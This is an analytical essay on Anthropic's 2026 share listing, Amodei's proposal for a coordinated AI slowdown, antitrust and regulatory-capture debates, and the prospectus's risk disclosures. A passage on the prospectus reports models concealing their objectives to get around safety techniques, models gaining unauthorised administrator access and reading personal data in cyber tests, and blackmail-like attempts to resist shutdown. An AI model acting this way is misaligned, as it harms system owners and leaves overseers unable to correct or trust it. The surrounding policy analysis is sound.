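Karpf's point about Anthropic's listing therefore depends on how many sincere companies would have listed. If 90% of them would have postponed, Anthropic's decision to go ahead should cut the reader's estimate of the chance that it is sincere to about 10%. Amodei's view implies that few would have postponed. He thinks careful developers must stay at the frontier to influence the rest of the industry, and that staying there takes an enormous amount of money. This reasoning is coherent, but it is also convenient because it would justify almost any sale of shares.

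The acts of September differ widely in what they cost:

| Act | Cost to whoever did it | Would someone insincere do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's three-word endorsement | Almost nothing | Easily |
| Amodei's essay | Some legal risk before the share sale, and some risk of unsettling investors | Yes, if warnings help to sell shares |
| Altman ruling out a 2026 listing | Little, because OpenAI had financial reasons to wait and private investors willing to pay | Quite possibly |
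| Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators | The risk that they publish something damaging | Less likely |
| Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | Shares he would have begun to receive two months later | Unlikely |
| Cancelling a share sale or ending training, as Luria described | Tens of billions of dollars or more | Very unlikely, and no company did it |

Of the three chief executives' actions, Anthropic's promise on evaluators comes closest to a signal that separates careful developers from careless ones, because lasting access for outsiders should hurt a careless developer more. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can redact commercially sensitive material, which can weaken the signal by giving a careless company less to fear. Altman's matching promise would have been stronger evidence if OpenAI had made it before Anthropic did, because refusing afterwards would have looked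 bad.

Anthropic had taken a greater financial risk earlier in the year by resisting the Pentagon, a very large potential customer, over autonomous weapons. That is fair evidence that the company will sometimes put a principle ahead of revenue. But the principle was about how customers use its models, and keeping to it did not require Anthropic to develop them more slowly.

### What would one expect to see?

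The marketing argument combines a claim about effects with a claim about motives, and they call for different evidence.

If warnings do increase demand, investors and customers should respond well to them, but the early signs were mixed. Randall reported that AI shares fell around the world on the Monday after Amodei's essay because investors feared that a slowdown would spread through the industry and curb adoption. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) noted that Anthropic nevertheless sold $81.3 billion of shares in November with a prospectus full of warnings. Neither event shows the effect of the danger itself, because the September fall was a reaction to the proposed slowdown and the buyers in November could also see Anthropic's revenue growing several times over.

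The warnings did not obviously make AI more appealing to business customers. An advertising trade publication covered the employees' July letter under the headline *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026). The letter had asked only for the ability to slow down later, but even that worried a group of likely buyers.

Governments also respond to danger, and they can stop sales altogether. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) wrote that the government had now blacklisted Anthropic twice and had shown that it would switch off a flagship product overnight, which investors would have to consider in a company valued at nearly $1 trillion. Semafor wrote that it is hard to float such a company "if one of your key products isn't even on the market". A reputation for building dangerous models therefore has a commercial cost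 that the four steps leave out.

If executives issue warnings *in order to* sell, several other things should follow:

- They should prefer dangers that flatter the product. Amodei's botnet prediction does suggest great power, but Anthropic also admitted that poor filtering of its training tasks had contributed to its own incidents, and OpenAI admitted that it had left its monitoring system off. Those are failures of competence, and no buyer would pay extra for them.

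- Staff should be calmer in private, or after they leave. Coxon said the opposite on his way out, and Marks said that more senior employees tended to worry more. Most current employees own shares or hope to, so the testimony of people who have left and of researchers outside the companies is worth more than theirs.

- The warnings should fade once the shares are sold. This will take time to test, because most insiders cannot sell for months after the listing and will want the price to hold until then.

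- Executives should welcome it when someone else calls their product dangerous. In June the White House worried that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5. According to Semafor, Anthropic brushed the concern aside, and the export controls followed.

The Fable 5 episode counts against the idea that Anthropic promotes danger to win sales, since the company played the danger down when a product was at stake. It is also a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's candour. Amodei's warnings in September were mostly about future models and the whole industry, whereas officials in June were worried about a model that Anthropic was already selling. A company can sincerely fear what AI will become and still be slow to accept that its current product is unsafe. Outside evaluators would be most useful for checking what companies say about the safety of their current products.

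## Would a slowdown benefit the companies that ask for it?

A slowdown that applied to every company could benefit Anthropic and OpenAI, because it would save them money and make it harder for rivals to overtake them. Critics suspect that the companies issue warnings to win such rules, a practice known as regulatory capture. This argument explains the request to slow down better than the marketing argument does, because a company can benefit from limits on its own development if they also hold back its competitors.

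The leading companies could gain in three ways:

- Testing rules would cost small rivals proportionally more, and would be especially awkward for developers who give their models away.

- An agreed pace would keep the companies in their current order while Anthropic is ahead.

- Permission to coordinate would let competitors limit their spending together, which antitrust law normally forbids.

### Who would bear the cost of testing?

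The columnist Erick Erickson argues in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can easily absorb but a start-up cannot. If complying with new rules cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July, but 10% for a company with revenue of $500 million.

Anthropic's own proposal would exempt most smaller companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Developers below the model-size threshold would therefore be exempt. Erickson treated such a threshold as an entry requirement, writing that Anthropic would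 clear it and start-ups would not.

A company that grew past those thresholds would have more reason to object, because it would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic also wants to eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what models can do, because it expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train. That change could extend the requirements to smaller developers.

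The rules could be hardest on open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for anyone to download and run. Erickson names Meta as the most exposed competitor. By his account, Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford audits, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A regulator with the power to block dangerous models would therefore have to be surer that an open model is safe before allowing its release. That caution would be sensible, and it would also protect Anthropic and OpenAI from strong free alternatives to the models they sell.

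In August, David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, had objected to the idea of a regulator for a different reason. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues, and said it would handicap the United States against China. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but sometimes they thrive because regulation keeps newcomers out. Erickson gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

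The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly which routes, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, certifies that aircraft are safe. An agency that judges only safety has less room to protect established companies. Waiting for approval would also hurt Anthropic, whose customers pay for its newest models.

### What would happen to Anthropic's lead?

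Amodei's words give more support to the claim that an agreed pace would preserve the current order. He said an advantage of coordination was that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. Karpf, writing in Tech Policy Press, thinks Anthropic is winning the race and describes the plan as a series of proposals that all benefit the company.

A slower pace would also give the leading companies longer to sell each model. Erickson says Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If every developer progressed at half the speed, a free model would take about eight months to match Anthropic's instead of four.

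The value of a slowdown to Anthropic depends on what would happen to its lead without one. A company that expects rivals to catch up gains from a freeze. OpenAI was outselling Anthropic until the second quarter of 2026, so positions can change quickly. But Amodei believes that AI increasingly builds its own successors. If he is right, the company with the best model might expect to pull further ahead, and Anthropic would give up more than anyone else by agreeing to a limit.

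A desire to preserve Anthropic's lead cannot explain why Altman and Musk agreed, since their companies were behind. Saving money is a more plausible motive for OpenAI, which had much larger losses.

### What if two companies agree to delay a model?

Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year from AI subscriptions. Each could spend $3 billion to train a better model now. If only one does so, it takes $4 billion of sales from the other. If both do, neither gains customers. The table shows how much each company has left after paying for any training.

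| | Company B trains now | Company B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A trains now** | A: $7 billion; B: $7 billion | A: $11 billion; B: $6 billion |
| **Company A waits** | A: $6 billion; B: $11 billion | A: $10 billion; B: $10 billion |

A and B each earn more by training, whatever the other does. Both therefore train and end up with $7 billion each, and their customers get a better model. If they could agree to wait, each would keep $10 billion, but customers would not get the better model. Antitrust law exists to stop such agreements.

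Suppose the new model might also cause a catastrophe that would mostly harm people outside the companies. Waiting may then be much better for the public, but each company still saves the same $3 billion. Neither the saving nor a real danger is enough to establish whether the companies are asking for a delay in good faith.

In practice they would save less than in this example, because their compute commitments would still fall due.

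Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide alone to delay a product, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with rivals to do so. Safety is a poor defence for such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court said such arguments for limiting competition should be made to Congress.

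An essay in Lawfare argues that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust law discourages the leading AI companies from working together on safety, and that this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Lawyers and economists have not settled whether companies need new protection from antitrust law. One answer that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors to consider was that existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation from cooperation that is not.

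### How wide a waiver did the companies want?

Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The second step of his plan includes limits on the rate of progress, and a waiver for conversations would not obviously cover an agreement to hold back models, so the whole plan would need more than the waiver he described.

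By October the request had apparently grown. AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a company's customers.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already objected on 15 September, saying that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His worry is reasonable. Rules that keep newcomers out would make a pact among the existing companies easier to sustain, because customers would have no other suppliers.

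*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", but it still supports some cooperation and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

The idea of an antitrust exemption predates Amodei's essay. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence legislation earlier that year. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that an American exemption would not change European competition law.

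Altman, for his part, said on 14 September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes how they used these statements:

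- They treat Amodei's essay as an offer to rivals and Altman's reply as an acceptance. In their words, the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

- They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

- They want an injunction and triple damages, on the theory that slower improvement makes a paid subscription worth less.

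The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and an agreed limit is hard to find in the public statements. Lehane's confirmation of weeks of private work is more useful to them, because that work could have produced something more definite. As of 3 October, no court had certified the case as a class action on behalf of other subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

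The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies governed its safety. The plaintiffs object to rivals settling the matter among themselves, but not to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

A lasting cartel would also need the cooperation of companies that do not want one. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, compares such a cartel to the group of oil-exporting countries that limits supply to support prices. She notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to take part and that technology executives seem to compete by instinct. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed development while Meta did not, customers could switch to Meta. That makes a voluntary cartel unlikely, but it also gives the companies a commercial reason to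 want government limits that apply to every company.

### Why not simply slow down?

Sacks answered Amodei within about a day. He told the companies to slow down if they thought it necessary, and to stop pretending that antitrust law "has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He wrote that if they insisted on their own regulatory framework, people would know it was another attempt at regulatory capture. In The Patriot Post's *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2026), Thomas Gallatin similarly asked why Amodei did not order his own company to slow down if he thought AI might destroy humanity.

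Sacks is right about the law, and OpenAI had already held back a large training run in August without asking anyone. But he does not address the problem in the two-company example, where a company that waits alone falls from $7 billion to $6 billion while its rival rises from $7 billion to $11 billion. The rival still trains the dangerous model, so the public gains little from the first company's restraint. AI companies usually make this reply, and it is a good one when the competitors are evenly matched.

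The argument against slowing down alone is less convincing for a company in front. Anthropic could spend part of its lead on safety work and still have the best model, and it would lose less by doing so than any company behind it. If Amodei believes both that Anthropic is ahead and that disaster could be months away, he has some room to slow down alone, but in September he did not promise to do so.

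He did promise to admit outside evaluators without waiting for rivals or Congress. Sacks's complaint that the companies want their preferred rules first therefore applies to limits on speed but not to outside evaluation, which Anthropic had already adopted.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, as Constantin (2026) explained in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Erickson also supports liability because it grows with the damage a product does, whereas audits burden small companies most. He noticed that Amodei's essay did not mention it. Liability could work well for ordinary faults, but it would be much weaker for a catastrophe on the scale Amodei described. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a larger bill does little to restrain it. Liability and audits are compatible, and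 Europe's strict liability rules are due to take effect on 9 December.

### Should Amodei set the pace?

Karpf agrees with Amodei on more points than Sacks does. He accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he thinks the existing race for customers and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he rejects Amodei as the person to fix the problem. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned.

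His evidence is that Anthropic asks the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does. This would give Anthropic a real advantage, because only its rivals would have to change their practices. But the same is true of any company that adopts a safety practice before campaigning for it. Critics would have a stronger complaint if Anthropic had asked for rules it did not follow itself.

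Karpf also predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Because this prediction is about Anthropic's conduct, readers cannot confirm it from the text of the proposals.

Karpf would rather have public authorities set the terms. He cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. But in the autumn of 2026 Ferguson ran the commission, and he had said that Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, would set AI policy. Karpf's objection to self-regulation is sound in principle, but the government was not then offering to regulate the companies itself.

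### Who pays the evaluators?

The conservative commentator David Strom went further than Karpf. In *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies* (2026), he claimed that the companies wanted a private organisation to become the industry's regulator in practice, and that AI companies funded it. The organisation Amodei named was METR.

METR's account of its funding contradicts the claim. It is a nonprofit funded mostly by donations, and it says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute, and it gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

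The companies METR studies give it free use of their models, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. Its work would suffer if a company withdrew this access, so METR is not wholly independent of them.

Sacks made the more careful charge that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The part about investors has some support. METR lists funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which, according to Erickson's column in The Patriot Post, directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. METR's published ban on donations covers employees of AI companies but doesn't mention investors. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a favourable report, though nothing in METR's account shows that donors influence its findings.

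METR's size could be as much of a problem as its funding. It lists about 25 technical staff, enough for a team of five at each of five companies, with nobody left for its other research. Even an honest team of that size can miss a good deal inside a company with thousands of employees.

Anthropic's June proposal has better safeguards than its September promise. It would require each evaluator to have no financial ties to the developer, and would set up a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop companies from shopping around for the most lenient one. The September promise lets Anthropic choose its evaluator.

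Assigning evaluators to developers would answer much of the criticism, because an evaluator could not lose business by being strict. A public body could pay the evaluators from a levy it collected from all large developers, which would cut the link between a company's payment and the verdict on its models. Evaluators might still hope for a job at Anthropic later, so the body might also have to impose a waiting period before they could take one.

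### How much is a guess about motive?

The wording of the proposals shows that Anthropic wanted rivals to face the same audits, hoped to keep its commercial position and sought permission to coordinate, but it does not show why. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), Strom grants that some dangers of AI are real but alleges that the companies want a cartel that becomes "too big to fail" and saves them from financial ruin. However, Amodei did not ask for a rescue in the three steps he proposed, and Anthropic's operating loss was too small to suggest that it needed one. The suspicion is more plausible for OpenAI because of its losses.

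John P. Ruehl claims that warnings help the largest companies consolidate their position. This is easier to defend than a claim about motives, because rules can strengthen a leading company whether or not its chief executive intended them to.

Erickson tried to show intent by tracing money. He reported that Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in the company. He also reported that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's announcement belonged to people running groups that receive money from Tallinn's fund. He concluded that Anthropic's owners also finance the movement demanding that the company be regulated.

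The overlap is relevant, but it has an innocent explanation. People who have feared advanced AI for years might well fund safety campaigns and also invest in the company they consider most careful. Coxon's public attack on Anthropic also fits poorly with a plan to enrich its owners. Erickson disclosed that he had asked Claude to draw the connections and that it wrote nearly all of the column. The fact that Claude wrote a case against its own developer adds no evidence about what Anthropic intended.

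*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records that Anthropic had asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation were lawful under antitrust rules. Because that request came before the share sale, it counts against the idea that the company invented the legal problem for the listing, though it could have wanted less competition then too.

Anthropic's position on state laws is harder to reconcile with regulatory capture. Companies trying to escape strict regulation often ask Congress for a weak national law that overrides tougher state ones. Anthropic backed AI transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and said in June that Congress should override state laws only with federal rules that are at least as strict.

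## What does Anthropic's share prospectus say about danger and slowing down?

Anthropic's prospectus told investors that advanced AI might threaten humanity, and that the company's own safety measures could put it behind competitors and cost investors money. Anthropic did not offer to slow down alone. Its business plan relies on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei had written in September that companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all".

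The company published the prospectus on 26 October, six weeks after the essay, and amended it three times before selling any shares.

### Why a prospectus lists dangers

SEC rules require a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstates an important fact or leaves out one that it should include. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company's main defences are that the buyer already knew the truth or that the shares fell for some other reason. Directors and the executives who sign the statement, including the chief executive, are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

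Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, and damages depend on how far the shares fall below that price. If the price halved because of a danger the company had hidden, buyers could claim up to about $41 billion. Their claims would be based on the text in force on the date the registration took effect, which Anthropic (2026) gave as 18 November.

A frightening warning in a prospectus protects the seller as well as informing the buyer, because buyers can hardly complain later about a risk that the company described to them. Leaving out a real risk could be ruinous, so lawyers put in nearly everything they can think of, even unlikely risks, since listing them does little harm.

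An article from The State of AI argues that existential risk had been an easy subject for Anthropic for five years because it was part of the brand, but that a prospectus is different because management is legally liable for what it says there. Liability does discourage a company from playing a danger down, but it does much less to discourage exaggeration. Exaggerating a danger lowers the share price, if anything, and buyers who paid too little have no loss to sue over. Frightening risk factors are therefore weak evidence that executives are worried.

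Anthropic also had little choice about mentioning extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) attempted a draft of that risk factor two days before Amodei's essay appeared. If Anthropic had left extinction out and an AI disaster had then made the share price collapse, the buyers' lawyers would have quoted in court the warning from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, that the risk was more than 10%.

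The prospectus's statements about what has already happened are better evidence than its warnings about what might happen. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already occurred as only a possibility. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to disclose past failures accurately.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its models

Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the length of the risk factors at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. Length alone is a poor measure of danger, though. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and few people consider quantum computers an extinction risk.

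The introduction is mostly hopeful. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach "if managed well", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In their letter to shareholders, which is closer to advertising than the risk factors are, the founders called Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization".

Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot". The passive voice matters because Anthropic used it to tell investors that some people are worried without saying whether the company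 agrees. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, pointed out that Amodei's own estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is between 10% and 25%.

Other warnings were more specific:

- Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models.

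- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

- Models may work on their own too fast for human reviewers to keep up.

- An AI catastrophe could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to take administrator control, then collected more login details, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. The company reported no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight or to achieve anything other than the tasks it had given them. It also said that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail,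 including attempts to resist being shut down.

Gary Marcus argues that the summer's rogue agents were just bad software and that somebody will have to pay for the damage such software does. The prospectus's insurance warning supports his point about payment. Its other admissions fit his description of the agents less well, because ordinary bad software does not get better at hiding its faults from the people testing it.

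*Fortune* published two quite different readings of the prospectus. Its reporter Nolan thought the risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company had written very little about the risks to everyone else. He noted that investors got the prospectus as a result of the railway manias, and argued that AI needs a second one.

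Anthropic did name several dangers to the public, such as biological weapons, surveillance by authoritarian governments and the concentration of wealth and power. But it listed them as risks to its business, because that is what the law requires. Chakravorti's complaint is really about the law, and it is a good one. An investor who loses money because Anthropic hid a danger can sue over the prospectus, but a bystander injured by the same danger cannot. The risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its models come closer to what he wants, but the company decides what to put in them.

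### What caution could cost shareholders

Anthropic told investors about one concrete delay, in which it put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of data. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model.

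A month's delay is a real sacrifice in a business where a competitor can take the lead within a quarter. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect the model from theft, since the model is its product. The delay is better evidence that the company takes security seriously than that it would hold back a model because of doubts about alignment.

Anthropic warned that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. Slower growth would hurt more because some of its compute commitments require minimum payments whatever the demand. Its success depends largely on having the best models, but it also warned that their capabilities might "advance more rapidly" than its ability to build safeguards for them. Investors could therefore also lose money if Anthropic is not careful enough.

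The best-documented example in the prospectus of a principle harming Anthropic's business is its dispute with the Pentagon over mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic told investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

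### Who could order a slowdown?

Outside shareholders could not stop the board from slowing down, at least by voting. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows who holds the votes:

| Share class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company whose initial members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors |
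| A | Public investors, among others | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

The T, F and E shares carry no right to profits. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors.

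Mowshowitz doubted that the trust would often act as the independent check on the founders that it is meant to be. On his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule it, and it will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He also thought it looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic lists AI safety as one of the trustees' areas of expertise, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise.

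A lawsuit would not be much easier than a vote. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where directors meet their duty to balance profit against the company's public purpose if their decision is informed, free of personal interest and one that some sensible person would approve. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if together they own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed, at least $2 million worth of shares. People outside the company cannot sue over it.

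This protects the board whether or not it slows down. Anthropic warned buyers that its directors' duties might conflict with the buyers' financial interests and reduce the value of their Class A shares. But people harmed by a reckless release could not use the same duties to force a delay. If Anthropic does not slow down, its founders will not be able to blame the votes of outside shareholders. They could still say they need a high share price to raise money and keep staff, which is probably how the market will pressure them.

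### How the statement on acceleration changed

Anthropic substantially changed one paragraph of the risk factors in the two weeks after 26 October. The paragraph concerns a threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's own rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the paragraph's three versions, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers the second in detail.

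| Version | Had Anthropic met the threshold? | Would it notice an acceleration in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It had not designated any current model as exceeding it | Perhaps not until afterwards |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" it | It had already missed one until afterwards |
| 10 November | Yes, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress | Same admission as on 2 November |

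Anthropic would meet the threshold if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubled the pace of progress, so that models improved as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two. Under the policy, this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

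Several conditions apply to the doubling:

- The pace must be compared with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help.

- Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.

- The trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues.

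Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling. On 10 November it relied on expectation and said it was not relying on observations of current models. The day before, it had written in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

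A company has good reason to act on a forecast, because test scores arrive only after the research that produced them. If it waits for proof, it learns too late that it has sped up. Anthropic admitted that this had already happened to it. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It also withheld forecasts from the public version of METR's November assessment, saying they could help competitors.

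Legal risk is a simpler explanation for the timing of the 10 November amendment than a wish to promote the shares. Once Anthropic's assessment had changed, leaving the October wording in place would have invited a lawsuit. A cynic could point out that the amendment also contained the price range for the shares, and that news that AI is about to double the pace of Anthropic's research is hardly a warning to investors who are paying for growth. But a company looking for publicity would probably have announced the news separately, and Zinner found no such announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

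Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to slowing down. Its plans for that stage include recording critical development work, using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, doing more security research, and testing alignment systematically. The policy has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

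### How the prospectus compares with the September essay

Mowshowitz's summary of the company's position on pacing closely matches the essay. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but the other measures had to apply across the industry. Amodei had promised no more than this in September, so on this point he told the public and investors the same thing.

Amodei described the danger more forcefully than the prospectus does. He forecast an AI botnet, giving a period of 6 to 12 months and an estimate of the damage. The corresponding risk factor, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", includes no date or sum of money. This omission does not show that Amodei believed his forecast any less in October, because a lawyer would normally remove a dated prediction that nobody can verify. American law shields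 many companies' forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

The essay also made a stronger claim than the prospectus about the speed of AI progress. Six weeks after Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement had sharply sped up progress, the company told investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding its threshold for such acceleration. Both could be true, since progress can speed up a great deal without reaching the threshold of doubling. But the October version of the prospectus gave a calmer impression than the essay, and Anthropic removed most of that difference on 10 November.

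In the prospectus, Anthropic gave investors a fuller account of the downsides than Amodei had. His reassurance about commercial advantage assumed coordination, but Anthropic warned investors that without coordination, its own caution could let competitors get ahead. He had also been hopeful about interpretability, but Anthropic told investors that it might become worse at measuring alignment as its models learned to hide more.

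The two documents are hardest to reconcile on recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei had told the public that companies should perhaps not do this at all. He could answer that Anthropic has to pursue it as long as its competitors do, and that this is why he wants a collective limit. That answer would be consistent with everything he asked for in September, but Anthropic was still asking investors to fund the acceleration that he wanted governments and rivals to help him restrain.

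## How did investors respond to the calls and to the share sale?

Investors sold chipmakers' shares on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, but the wider market lost only about half a percent and recovered within a month. In November, investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest IPO on record, at a valuation about a quarter below the $2 trillion the company had been considering in September. Anthropic was able to sell its shares despite the warnings of catastrophe, but it is hard to tell whether the warnings raised or lowered the price, because interest rates, the midterm elections and the company's own growth also affected it.

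### The Monday after the essay

Amodei published on a Saturday, so shareholders could first react on Monday 14 September. Chipmakers fell most. By late morning Nvidia was down more than 3%, and Intel, AMD and Marvell were down between 5% and 6%, as Roytburg reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a widely used measure of chip shares, had lost almost 6%. The main US indexes then made up much of their early losses, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). The closing figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026):

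| Index or sector | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | −1.67% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −0.29% |
| Communication services companies in the S&P 500 | +2.79% |

Xinhua blamed the fall mainly on the calls for a slowdown, but investors had other worries that day. Oil had risen above $105 a barrel, the interest rate on 30-year US government debt had reached 5.38%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that Wednesday. Any of these could explain a half-percent fall in the whole market, but they are a much weaker explanation for why Alphabet rose almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while the companies that sell them chips fell.

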